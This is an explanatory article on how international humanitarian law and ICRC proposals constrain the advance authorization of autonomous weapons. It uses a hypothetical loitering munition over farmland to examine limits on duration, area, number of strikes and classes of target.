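# Limits on time, area and target type when autonomous weapons are authorized in advance

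## How an autonomous weapon is authorized before its target is known

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The person authorizes the use of force, but exactly what the weapon hits, when and where depends on what its sensors later detect. Landmines are a crude example, and warships have long carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Drones, vehicles and boats that cover wide areas for long periods can also work this way. Lawyers, diplomats and armed forces have therefore argued since the early 2010s about how far in advance, across how large an area and against what kinds of object a person may authorize force.

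Much of that argument is about proposals by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organization that states have tasked, through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, with protecting and assisting people affected by armed conflict. In 2021 the ICRC recommended binding limits on the targets, duration and area of use of autonomous weapons. Governments discuss such limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

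### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives onto a target and explodes. In a hypothetical case, a commander has drone pictures from 05:30 that show enemy armoured vehicles moving into farmland. Staff load a munition with a target profile, the sensor pattern that will trigger a strike, which in this case is the outline and engine heat of an armoured vehicle. They draw a box of ten kilometres by five on the map, outside which the munition may not attack, and set a two-hour period. At 06:00 the commander orders the launch. This order is both the activation and an advance authorization, which is a human decision that permits a later use of force before anyone knows its exact target, time and place.

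The munition then flies a search pattern over the box. Its camera and heat sensor scan the ground, and its software compares each object they detect with the profile. Most objects don't match. At 07:20 a vehicle does, and the munition dives. If that vehicle had stayed under trees, the munition might have struck another one four kilometres away at 07:45, or used up its two hours without striking anything. The commander has set the rule for striking, but which vehicle meets it depends on what drives through the box.

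The target profile differs from the target class, which is the kind of object the commander means to permit. The ICRC (2021), in the background paper to its position on autonomous weapons, described the profile as a generalized proxy for a target. Sensors can measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, but none of these shows directly whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy's army or whether a family has stopped beside it. Two kinds of error can result. In a false match, an object outside the class fits the profile. The ICRC's example is a civilian car or bus that triggers a weapon meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers. In the second kind, the weapon correctly matches a target, such as an enemy tank, but a strike would kill people nearby whom the commander had no reason to expect.

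The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if no person chooses its specific target. A munition is therefore not autonomous if an operator picks out one tank over a video link, even if the munition then locks on and steers itself into that tank. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous, nor does software that only advises a human who decides. A mine with a pressure plate meets the definition, so artificial intelligence is not necessary. At a UN (2026) press briefing in Geneva, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, pointed out that operators can use a number of weapons either by remote control or autonomously. The ICRC had warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, could turn many remote-controlled systems into autonomous ones. In such cases the machine changes little, and the difference is what a person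 has authorized it to do.

Armed forces have several reasons to want such weapons. Remote control needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, but the munition over the farmland keeps searching without one. An autonomous weapon can also react faster than an operator, deny an area to the enemy without soldiers on watch, and operate in numbers too large for a team of operators to steer. Some proponents add that it would be more precise than a weapon under direct control, or would comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC rejects both claims. It argues that people use the weapon in either case, so the comparison should be between people who strike targets they have chosen and people who strike targets they have not, and the second group knows less about the target. This argument is based on how the weapons function, not on trials, and its strength depends on the alternative.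 An operator who watches the tank on video until impact knows more than the commander in the example, but a gunner who fires shells at an hour-old map reference may not.

### What the law asks of the person who activates the weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every such authorization. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful.

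People, not weapons, must fulfil these duties, which is hard when they do not know what the weapon will hit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the difficulty into challenges of numbers, context and predictability.

The legal rules call for value judgements, but the weapon runs on technical indicators. Proportionality is the clearest example, because expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The commander's staff therefore cannot load into the munition a figure for how many farm workers' lives one tank is worth. Statistical tools may help a person weigh the two, but many of the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues cite hold that such tools cannot replace the person's decision.

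Context is a challenge because circumstances can change between authorization and the strike. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time of the attack. A house becomes a civilian object again when soldiers leave it, and civilians may walk up to a vehicle that stood alone ten minutes earlier. The user's assumptions must therefore still hold when the weapon strikes, which Boulanin and colleagues called "fundamental" to the attack's lawfulness.

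The effects of an autonomous weapon are hard to predict even when its software is simple and its designers fixed every rule in advance. The program may do exactly what they intended, but its effects will still vary with what surrounds the target at a time and place the user did not know. Some systems also use machine learning to adjust, after activation, how they select targets, so their users are uncertain about the weapon as well as the surroundings.

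The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in October 2025, argues that because commanders cannot assess the one strike that will happen, they must assess all the strikes that could happen throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The commander in the example must therefore consider every farmyard, crossroads and field track in fifty square kilometres, at any moment between 06:00 and 08:00. A smaller area or shorter period leaves fewer possibilities to consider. The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints that limit the number of potential outcomes. This is the main legal argument for limits on time, area and target type, and it applies whether the attack begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold, or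 at some later point, as other lawyers do.

### Where the proposed limits came from

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. States began to discuss them under the CCW in 2014, and in 2015 the ICRC called for internationally agreed limits. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the CCW talks from 2016. By 2019 the states had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but they had not agreed on what kind of human control this required in practice, or how much.

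SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop on that question in Stockholm in June 2019, and the 2020 report grew out of it. The experts there fell into two broad camps. Some regarded the three challenges as engineering problems: as weapons improve, users can hand them more tasks and need to control them less during an attack. Others took the challenges as signs of a limit in the law itself, since IHL demands judgements in context from the people who attack, however good the weapon. The disagreement is deep, because for the first camp any limit on duration or area is provisional. Yet Boulanin and colleagues found that both camps accepted the same minimum set of practical controls:

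- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, which restrict the type of target and the task, set bounds in time and space, constrain the weapon's effects, and allow for deactivation and fail-safes;
- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for as long as the operation lasts;
- controls through human–machine interaction, which let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

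These limits all have to apply when someone uses the weapon, not only when engineers design it. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot replace the user's control during a specific attack. Even if engineers tested a target profile thoroughly two years ago, the commander still has to decide whether it suits this farmland this morning.

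On 12 May 2021 the ICRC turned this work into recommendations to states. Until then it had left open whether the limits should be law, policy standards or shared practice. Now it asked for new legally binding rules. States should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They should also prohibit autonomous weapons that someone designs or uses to apply force against persons. The munition in the example escapes this second ban because its profile describes vehicles, although a tank has a crew. It falls instead under the third recommendation, that states regulate the design and use of all remaining autonomous weapons in order to protect civilians and civilian objects, uphold IHL and safeguard humanity. The ICRC wanted them to do so through a combination of four kinds of limit:

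- **Types of target.** States might, for example, allow only military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as warships, as opposed to objects that become targets through their use, purpose or location.
- **Duration, geographical scope and scale of use.** One purpose of these limits is to enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack".
- **Situations of use.** States might confine the weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
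- **Human–machine interaction.** Requirements here should above all secure effective human supervision, and intervention and deactivation in good time.

The list closely follows the 2020 report. The ICRC split the parameters of use, separating the type of target from time, area and scale, and turned the controls on the environment into limits on situations of use. In the background paper, "scale" covers the number of strikes a weapon may carry out. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* of March 2024, which put the limits into something close to treaty language, made it a cap on the number of engagements, meaning single applications of force to a target. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, but without a cap the same two-hour authorization permits a drone with six missiles to strike six times, the last in surroundings that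 the first five strikes have altered.

The phrase about a specific attack explains why the ICRC treats duration, area and scale together. An order that let a fleet of munitions find and attack armoured vehicles along an entire front for a month would satisfy the limit on target type, but it would cover many separate attacks, and the person who gave it could know almost nothing about where and when they would happen. Limits on time, area and number of strikes keep an authorization small enough for someone to judge it as one attack, using particular facts about the enemy and the civilians nearby.

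The ICRC's recommendation sets no numerical limits, including on period or area, and its phrases about target types and situations of use are examples ("such as") of how a state might set limits. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the CCW's experts that August, the ICRC said that the recommendations were not "ready-made treaty text" and that states would have to work out the finer details.

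### How armed forces already confine these weapons

In the same statement, the ICRC said its proposals were consistent with current military practice. The background paper supports this with examples of autonomous weapons that the ICRC found in service in 2021. These included air defences on warships and at military bases, which fire at incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Tanks carried "active protection" weapons against similar threats. Armed forces also had loitering weapons with autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles, and certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions (which fire when their own sensors detect a target) for attacking ships and tanks.

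Users limited these weapons in the four ways that the ICRC wanted to make law. They used them mostly against objects whose military character is stable, such as projectiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons worked in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many were fixed in place. Most operated only where there were no civilians, for instance on the high seas far from shipping lanes, or behind fences, warning signs and air exclusion zones that kept civilians away. Almost all had a human operator who watched in real time and could override the weapon or switch it off.

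A ship's missile defence shows how these limits work together. The weapon moves only with the ship and fires at objects that fly towards it like missiles. The attack is over in moments, so the facts behind the authorization have little time to change. The loitering munition over farmland lacks most of these advantages, because it moves, searches for much longer than a missile takes to approach, and flies over places where civilians live and work. An armoured vehicle is a military object by nature, but a sensor may confuse it with a tractor more easily than it would confuse a missile with anything civilian. So even in 2021, the claim that the limits matched existing practice was far more accurate for defensive weapons than for searching ones. The ICRC described what is "generally" or mostly the case, and published no counts of systems or missions that would show how large the exceptions were.

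A UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya in March 2020 in which one side pursued retreating forces and supply convoys with armed drones and loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's statement that the programming of these munitions let them attack without a data link to an operator. If so, nobody could have supervised or stopped any attack made without that link. The quoted passage does not show, however, that any particular strike took place without an operator choosing the target.

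Five years after its recommendations, the ICRC's account had changed only in part. Its 2025 position paper still reported that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, that most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of them. But it also described a recent trend towards looser constraints on where and against what the weapons may be used. In August 2026 Gisel told reporters that autonomous weapons "are used in broader environments" and that this raises the risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). He knew of no confirmed case in which fully autonomous weapons had targeted human beings, though he thought practice was heading that way. The trend is plausible, and the ICRC has delegates working in the conflicts concerned, but it too gives no figures.

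Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a strike was autonomous, because a remotely controlled strike can leave the same wreckage. At the August briefing, a journalist asked about a report from Ukraine that an AI-guided autonomous weapon had killed three civilians. Neither Gisel nor the UN disarmament official could comment on the case, and both stressed that the use of AI does not by itself show that a weapon is autonomous. Determining that would require knowing what the operator saw and chose before the strike.

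The limits that militaries observed by choice have not become binding rules. States dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature from the draft text of the CCW's experts, and the ICRC asked them to restore it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Apart from the treaties on mines, no international agreement written for autonomous weapons limits how large the box may be or how long the munition may search, so the commander has to derive both limits from the general rules of IHL.

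## Working out which human judgments must still hold when force is used

The commander has to derive the size of the box and the length of the search from general rules, which come mostly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The rules on attacks are in Articles 48 to 58 (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Each rule requires a judgment about certain facts. Some of these facts, such as whether the enemy's army uses a certain model of tank, hardly change in a day, while others, such as who is standing next to the tank, change in minutes. How early a person can make a judgment depends on how quickly the relevant facts change.

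### Whom the rules bind

*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, a chapter on the law of nuclear war, counts 174 states parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not joined, although several of them build loitering munitions. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist both in the protocol and in customary law, and the customary rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

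States agree more firmly on the main duties in customary law than on their details. *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* notes that states outside the protocol often depart from its norms in practice. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as binding, but in 2006 it objected to the method of the ICRC's study of customary law. Until 2023 the US Law of War Manual also denied that custom requires attackers to presume that a person or object is civilian when in doubt. A revision that year told commanders to make that presumption.

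Article 49(3) also limits the articles to fighting that may affect civilians on land, including attacks from the sea or air against targets on land. They leave the rest of the law of naval and air warfare unchanged. They therefore cover the munition over farmland but mostly do not cover a warship's missile defence on the open ocean.

| Provision | What a person has to judge | ICRC customary rule |
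|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | Does the object contribute effectively to military action, and would destroying it now bring a definite military advantage? | 8 |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Have we done everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives? | 16 |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Which weapon and method would best spare civilians? | 17 |
| Articles 57(2)(a)(iii) and 51(5)(b) | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive beside the military advantage? | 14, 18 |
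| Article 57(2)(b) | Has anything come to light that obliges us to cancel or suspend the attack? | 19 |
| Article 51(4) | Can we direct this weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects? | 11, 12 |
| Article 51(5)(a) | Are we treating separate targets in a populated place as one? | 13 |

### How early a person can make each judgment

Article 52(2) sets two conditions that must both hold "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage. A tank's contribution is stable, but that of a civilian lorry the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers lasts only as long as the journey. The ICRC adds that an object's intended future use depends on the enemy's plans, and that the clues to those plans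 are too varied to fit into a sensor profile. The advantage can lapse even for a tank, for instance if the crew has abandoned it or the attacker's own troops have captured it. Such changes are uncommon within two hours of ordinary fighting, so a commander can judge at 06:00 that an enemy tank will probably still be a lawful target at 07:20, but could rarely make the same judgment about a lorry.

When there is doubt, Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy's military action. A person who is unsure about an image can look again or ask a colleague, but for an autonomous munition somebody has to decide before launch how close a match must be to trigger a strike. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the certainty required depends on the circumstances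 and criticize treating it as a single threshold. If they are right, a minimum match score that is reasonable over an empty road at dawn may be too low when traffic starts, so the commander has to choose a score that suits the moment in the authorized period when the most certainty is required.

The duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a)(i) concerns the identity of the objects that the weapon will hit. Unlike an operator with a video link, the commander has no particular vehicle to check and can only verify indirectly, by establishing that the profile fits the enemy's armour and that nothing civilian in the box resembles it. William Boothby, formerly a lawyer in the Royal Air Force, argued in *How Far Will the Law Allow Unmanned Targeting to Go?* (2013) that planners could take the necessary precautions before launch in some settings, such as a remote desert or stretch of ocean, for a limited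 time. This is harder on farmland. If the farmers start their tractors at seven, pictures from 05:30 will not show the objects most likely to cause a false match.

"Feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, humanitarian as well as military. The ICRC concludes from this that staff must keep their information up to date until launch and, where they can, during the attack. It also concludes that an attacker cannot skip a check because the chosen weapon makes it impossible, if another available weapon would have allowed it. A commander who has a remotely piloted drone and a working link may therefore have to use the drone. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drone is no longer a feasible alternative, and this objection to using an autonomous weapon no longer applies. The ICRC also holds that technical features, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, do not by themselves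 fulfil the duty. Quéguiner, writing about precautions in general, accepts that their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes, but still regards them as clear standards of conduct.

Proportionality is still difficult to judge in advance, although Article 57(2)(a)(iii) refers to the harm an attacker may expect and the advantage the attacker anticipates. Expected harm depends on who will be near the target, which varies with the exact place and minute. The ICRC also includes indirect effects, such as those of damage to a city's essential services, however distant or delayed, provided the attacker could reasonably foresee them. Marco Sassòli argued in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that the advantage of hitting a lawful target also changes constantly with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting, so even a perfect machine could not apply the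 rule without constant updates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the munition could find a vehicle at any of twenty equally likely places in the box. Nineteen are empty fields, where a strike would harm no civilians, and one is a farmyard, where it would kill ten. The average is half a civilian death per strike, which a commander might accept for a tank. But any actual strike would kill either none or ten, and killing ten may be plainly excessive. Because the ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, the commander has to cut the farmyard out of the box. Some may object that attackers have always accepted a small chance that a shell goes astray, and that the treaty refers to expected harm. The ICRC's test partly allows for this, since it covers only changes that the user can reasonably foresee, but a farmyard on the map is foreseeable.

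The rules against indiscriminate attacks depend more on the weapon and the place than on the individual target, so a person can settle much of them beforehand. Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. SIPRI (2023) reports that lawyers disagree about how specific the objective must be. Some accept a class of targets, while others hold that for an autonomous weapon it must be one particular target. On the stricter view the munition would be unlawful from the start, because it seeks any armoured vehicle rather than a chosen one. The ICRC does not go that far. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user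 does not know what else could. It also reads Article 51(4) as ruling out weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time or space, which is the most direct basis in the treaty for limits on duration and area.

Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a city, village or similar concentration of civilians as one. Staff can check a map for such places the day before an attack because towns do not move, but a camp of displaced people can form overnight. A commander who treats a whole town as one target and fills it with munitions that each dive on a single vehicle is making the mistake the article forbids, even though no individual munition bombards an area.

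The duty to cancel or suspend an attack in Article 57(2)(b) is the one that nobody can perform in advance. It arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57(2)(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not say whom it binds, and nothing can become apparent if nobody is watching. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) in Sanremo described precautions as a continuous obligation, which usually lasts up to the strike and sometimes during it, for those with the authority and practical capability to act. On its own, that description would let a commander escape the duty by launching a weapon that nobody can reach. The ICRC closes this gap by requiring either a design that lets the user monitor the weapon and stop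 it in time, or a mechanism, with a backup, that destroys or disables it. This bears on duration because the less anyone can learn and do after launch, the more the judgment at launch has to cover.

Some parties to the protocol have declared that certain precautions apply only to commanders above a particular level. The speaker in Sanremo rejected this reading, and it fits portable munitions poorly. If a soldier in a platoon can launch one, either the soldier has to make the judgments those precautions require, or someone more senior has to make them first and restrict the soldier to acting within them.

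### One attack or many

Most of these rules apply to an "attack", so the judgments depend on how much force counts as a single attack. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It sets no maximum size or duration for an attack.

Suppose the weapon over the farmland is a drone with six missiles, and it strikes five vehicles in two hours. If the whole deployment is one attack, the commander can weigh the total civilian harm against the value of all five vehicles. If every engagement is an attack, each strike needs its own justification. Suppose also that four strikes harm no civilians and the fifth kills ten. Ten deaths may look excessive for one vehicle but not for five. The larger the deployment that counts as one attack, the more easily strikes that harm no civilians can offset a strike that would be unlawful alone.

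The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target, with one strike or several at once, as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and they no longer can after activation. It also cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks arise when someone lays the mine, not when a vehicle sets it off. On this reading, five attacks begin together at 06:00, and the limits on time, area and target type must be tight enough for the commander's judgment to cover all of them. Awkwardly, if the drone finds nothing, there is no engagement and so no attack, although the commander has had to take all the precautions for one.

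Lawyers who say an attack starts when the weapon engages a target avoid this oddity but create a worse one. The duties of those who "decide upon an attack" would then apply at 07:20, 80 minutes after the only human decision. Either such weapons could never satisfy the rules, or there would be nobody to perform the planning duties.

The closest thing to state support for the broad reading is a set of declarations on proportionality. The ICRC lists ten states (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom) that hold that military advantage means the advantage of the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". It cites section 5.12.2.1 of the US Law of War Manual for the same view. But the ten states made their declarations when they joined the protocol, between 1986 and 2001, before the debate on autonomous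 weapons began. The declarations also concern only the advantage side of the proportionality judgment. None of the ten states declared that everything a weapon does between launch and switch-off is one attack.

The ICRC accepts that several strikes may count as one attack, provided that the attack as a whole is a finite event with defined limits. Its test is how the strikes relate to each other. Strikes by loitering munitions on several radars may count together if they are part of an assault on one air-defence system, because the system is a single composite objective. Strikes on vehicles that happen to drive through the same farmland on the same morning do not. The campaign group Article 36 (2015) had earlier taken a similar view, accepting that an attack may comprise several uses of force but arguing that it must be "bounded in time and space". It also warned that autonomy could stretch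 the notion of an attack.

In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argues that counting each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons, while counting each activation would permit extensive autonomous activity. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* sets out several units between these two: all shots at one target, bursts at a small group, or all shots at targets with a shared characteristic. In its example, the same commander launches 13 attacks if each shot counts and 8 if each target does. Kwik proposes a scaling method for finding the most autonomous activity that a commander may lawfully treat as one attack. The unit based on a shared characteristic would suit armed forces best, because it would make "all enemy radars" one attack. But only the limit on target type would then restrict the attack, since radars can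 be hundreds of kilometres and several weeks apart.

Whether "attack" means the whole deployment or each engagement matters less for distinction than for proportionality. Article 57(2)(a)(i) refers to verifying "the objectives" in the plural, so even a commander who treats the deployment as one attack has to verify every target in it, and Article 52(2) still protects each civilian object separately. The broad reading mainly changes which harms and advantages may be weighed together. A commander who wants an authorization to satisfy either reading should therefore set limits under which each engagement would be proportionate on its own.

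### What the commander could have known

The law judges an attacker's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, not by hindsight. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 in the belief that Soviet troops were pursuing him. Although no such pursuit made the destruction necessary, the tribunal acquitted him on this charge because the facts as they appeared to him could justify his decision. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. The United States attached a similar understanding when it joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009.

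In the munition case, the commander had recent pictures of enemy vehicles at 06:00 and no sign of civilians. By this argument, if a family's car was beside the armoured vehicle at 07:20, that was bad luck, and the commander's judgment at 06:00 was still reasonable. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the moral tradition behind this argument, in which people have accepted for most of the history of long-range weapons that if circumstances change between launch and impact, the resulting deaths are terrible but not immoral, because the attacker acted on the best knowledge available.

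The reply is that the tradition assumes a decision made close in time to the facts it relies on. A gunner can't know what will happen in the seconds while a shell is in the air, and no choice of the gunner's could change that, but the commander chose the two hours. At 06:00 the commander reasonably knew that by 07:20 the pictures would be 110 minutes old and farm traffic would have begun. Rendulic was mistaken about the situation when he gave his order. This commander may have been right about the situation at launch, but gave an order that would operate in a different one. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, whose troops besieged Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. In this case, such a person would expect farmers to start work.

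If the reply rests on time alone, it would also count against cruise missiles. A missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour is in the air for about 68 minutes, and few lawyers would call its launch unlawful for that reason. The delay is tolerable because the attacker knows which building the missile will hit and can study that one place, including who works there, when they leave and which streets the blast would reach. The commander using the autonomous munition has to study fifty square kilometres and every vehicle that might drive into them. The age of the information matters in both cases, but an error about the cruise missile's target concerns one address, while the commander's possible errors grow with the area, the period and the number of things that fit the profile. The protection against hindsight therefore still applies, but the decision to commit force for that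 long, over that area and on those facts must be reasonable.

Some military lawyers would let the weapon make the judgment. They argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that future systems may do it as well as people or better. A weapon that could assess a farmyard at 07:20 would have fresher facts than any commander at 06:00. The ICRC answers that some duties expressly name those who plan or decide on an attack. The states in the CCW's expert group affirmed in 2019 that "human judgement is essential" to lawful use. The US Law of War Manual also starts from the principle that the rules bind persons and not weapons, but it concludes more permissively that a weapon need not make legal determinations if the people who use it comply with the law. On either view, the commander must still judge whether to rely on the software in this place and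 for this period, although better software may make that judgment easier.

These rules and arguments support a working definition, though no treaty uses it. An advance authorization is *valid* if the person who gives it could reasonably make the judgments that the law requires for every use of force it permits. An authorization can therefore be valid even if a strike goes wrong in a way that nobody could foresee, and finding no target does not make an invalid one valid. Like the ICRC, the definition looks at every engagement, but it leaves open whether a commander may count the advantage of related strikes together. Under this definition, the purpose of each limit is to remove strikes that the person at 06:00 could not have judged, whether by cutting out the farmyard, ending the search at seven or excluding lorries from the target class.

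### Whether the limits are already law

Governments and lawyers agree on much despite the deadlock in Geneva. Sari (2026) notes that the US Defense Department and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in similar terms. According to Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, states also agree that IHL applies. They disagree about how it applies and whether it is enough.

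One view is that existing rules already imply limits on time, area and target type. If a commander can judge the possible strikes in an area of five square kilometres but not in one of fifty, authorizing the larger area is already unlawful, regardless of any new treaty. The ICRC partly holds this view. It describes its recommendations as grounded in existing principles and expects that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already lead states to impose many of the limits. On this view, a missing limit can be evidence that the attacker failed to take precautions.

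The ICRC also holds a second view, that states should add new rules. Two of its proposals would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to places without civilians. These limits would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, because IHL lets an attacker strike objects that have become military through their use, and permits attacks near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. The ICRC says the new rules would complement existing law, not displace it. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, supporters in the CCW talks argue that distinction, proportionality and precautions date from a time when only humans made these judgments, and that a common treaty would stop each country from developing its own version of the rules. The drawback is that a fixed rule can be too strict in an empty sea and too lax beside a market.

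The United States and several allies prefer a third approach, under which limits are good practices that a commander chooses according to the mission. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a paper on principles and good practices to the CCW's experts. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) gives this approach some support by showing that many people share control in conventional air operations. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on a planned target may never see it and relies on intelligence and legal staff who approved it earlier. A rule that required one person to make every judgment at one moment would therefore fit few real operations. But dividing the judgments among several people does not loosen them, since the planned target is still a particular place that somebody has studied.

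The approaches agree more on some limits than on others. Limits on area and duration have the firmest basis in existing law because Articles 51(4) and 57 are hard to satisfy without them, though neither article sets a numerical limit. The case that existing law already requires the other restrictions is weaker, and a state that wants them to bind everyone needs a new agreement. A study that preceded the *Scenario Compendium* found that much of the dispute stems from long-standing disagreements about IHL that autonomous weapons amplify. The argument over the attack "as a whole" is a clear example. States consulted for the study showed little willingness to settle on a single interpretation but considerable interest in concrete measures to secure compliance.

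## Choosing the classes of target

The commander's order at 06:00 permitted strikes on armoured vehicles. Staff could instead have written "tanks", "military vehicles" or "vehicles carrying enemy soldiers", and an attacker may lawfully strike all of these. But some wordings make it easier to judge at 06:00 whether what the munition finds at 07:20 will still be a lawful target. That judgement depends on whether the objects keep their legal status for two hours and whether a sensor can tell them apart from everything else on the farmland.

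### Why some classes keep their status

The ICRC counts weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships as military by nature. A tank, for example, contributes to military action through its gun, armour and engine, which stay with it wherever it goes. Other objects count as military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use, and the ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. The hotel ceases to be a military objective when the troops leave, and the bridge may too if the enemy chooses another route, although neither structure has changed.

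In its August 2026 working paper for the CCW's experts, the ICRC illustrated the difference with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. This could happen within the two hours on the commander's farmland. Suppose the pictures from 05:30 show soldiers boarding a bus, and staff add buses to the permitted class. The soldiers get off at 06:40, the driver returns to the usual route, and at 07:20 the munition dives on a bus full of people on their way to work. Its sensors and software have worked correctly, since the object has the outline and engine heat of a bus and the order permitted buses. A sharper image of the outline would not have prevented the strike, because only the bus's passengers and purpose had changed.

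The presumption of civilian status in Article 52(3) also covers a bus but not a tank. The commander would need grounds for treating any bus the munition came across as military, not just the one in the pictures. The ICRC therefore rejects classifying objects as military broadly or in advance when they are not military by nature. It quotes a study group of the International Law Association, which found that this "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

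Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognize. In an ICRC comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of submarine, but utility trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Stable status and a distinctive appearance usually go together, but not always. An unarmoured lorry may belong to the army for its whole working life and still look like a haulier's lorry to a heat sensor. A ferry that the army has borrowed may be easy to identify because it is the only one on the lake, but it could return to civilian service at any hour. A commander therefore has to check both status and appearance before permitting a class of target.

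The ICRC describes the risk of hitting a protected object as "significantly lower" for objects that are military by nature, and supports this with reasoning and current practice, not with data on strikes. A very short authorization could narrow the gap between these objects and those that are military only because of their use, such as a bus carrying soldiers. If the soldiers' ride takes 70 minutes, they would probably still be aboard during a strike permitted only within two minutes of someone seeing them board. But anyone watching a bus that closely could usually choose it as the target, and would have little need for a weapon that searches.

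### Class, profile and chosen group

Staff can restrict targets to a legal class, to objects that fit a target profile, or to a specific group of objects. The profile only approximates the class. If both armies drive the same model of vehicle, the profile also fits the attacker's own vehicles. A vehicle under a camouflage net may belong to the class but not fit the profile.

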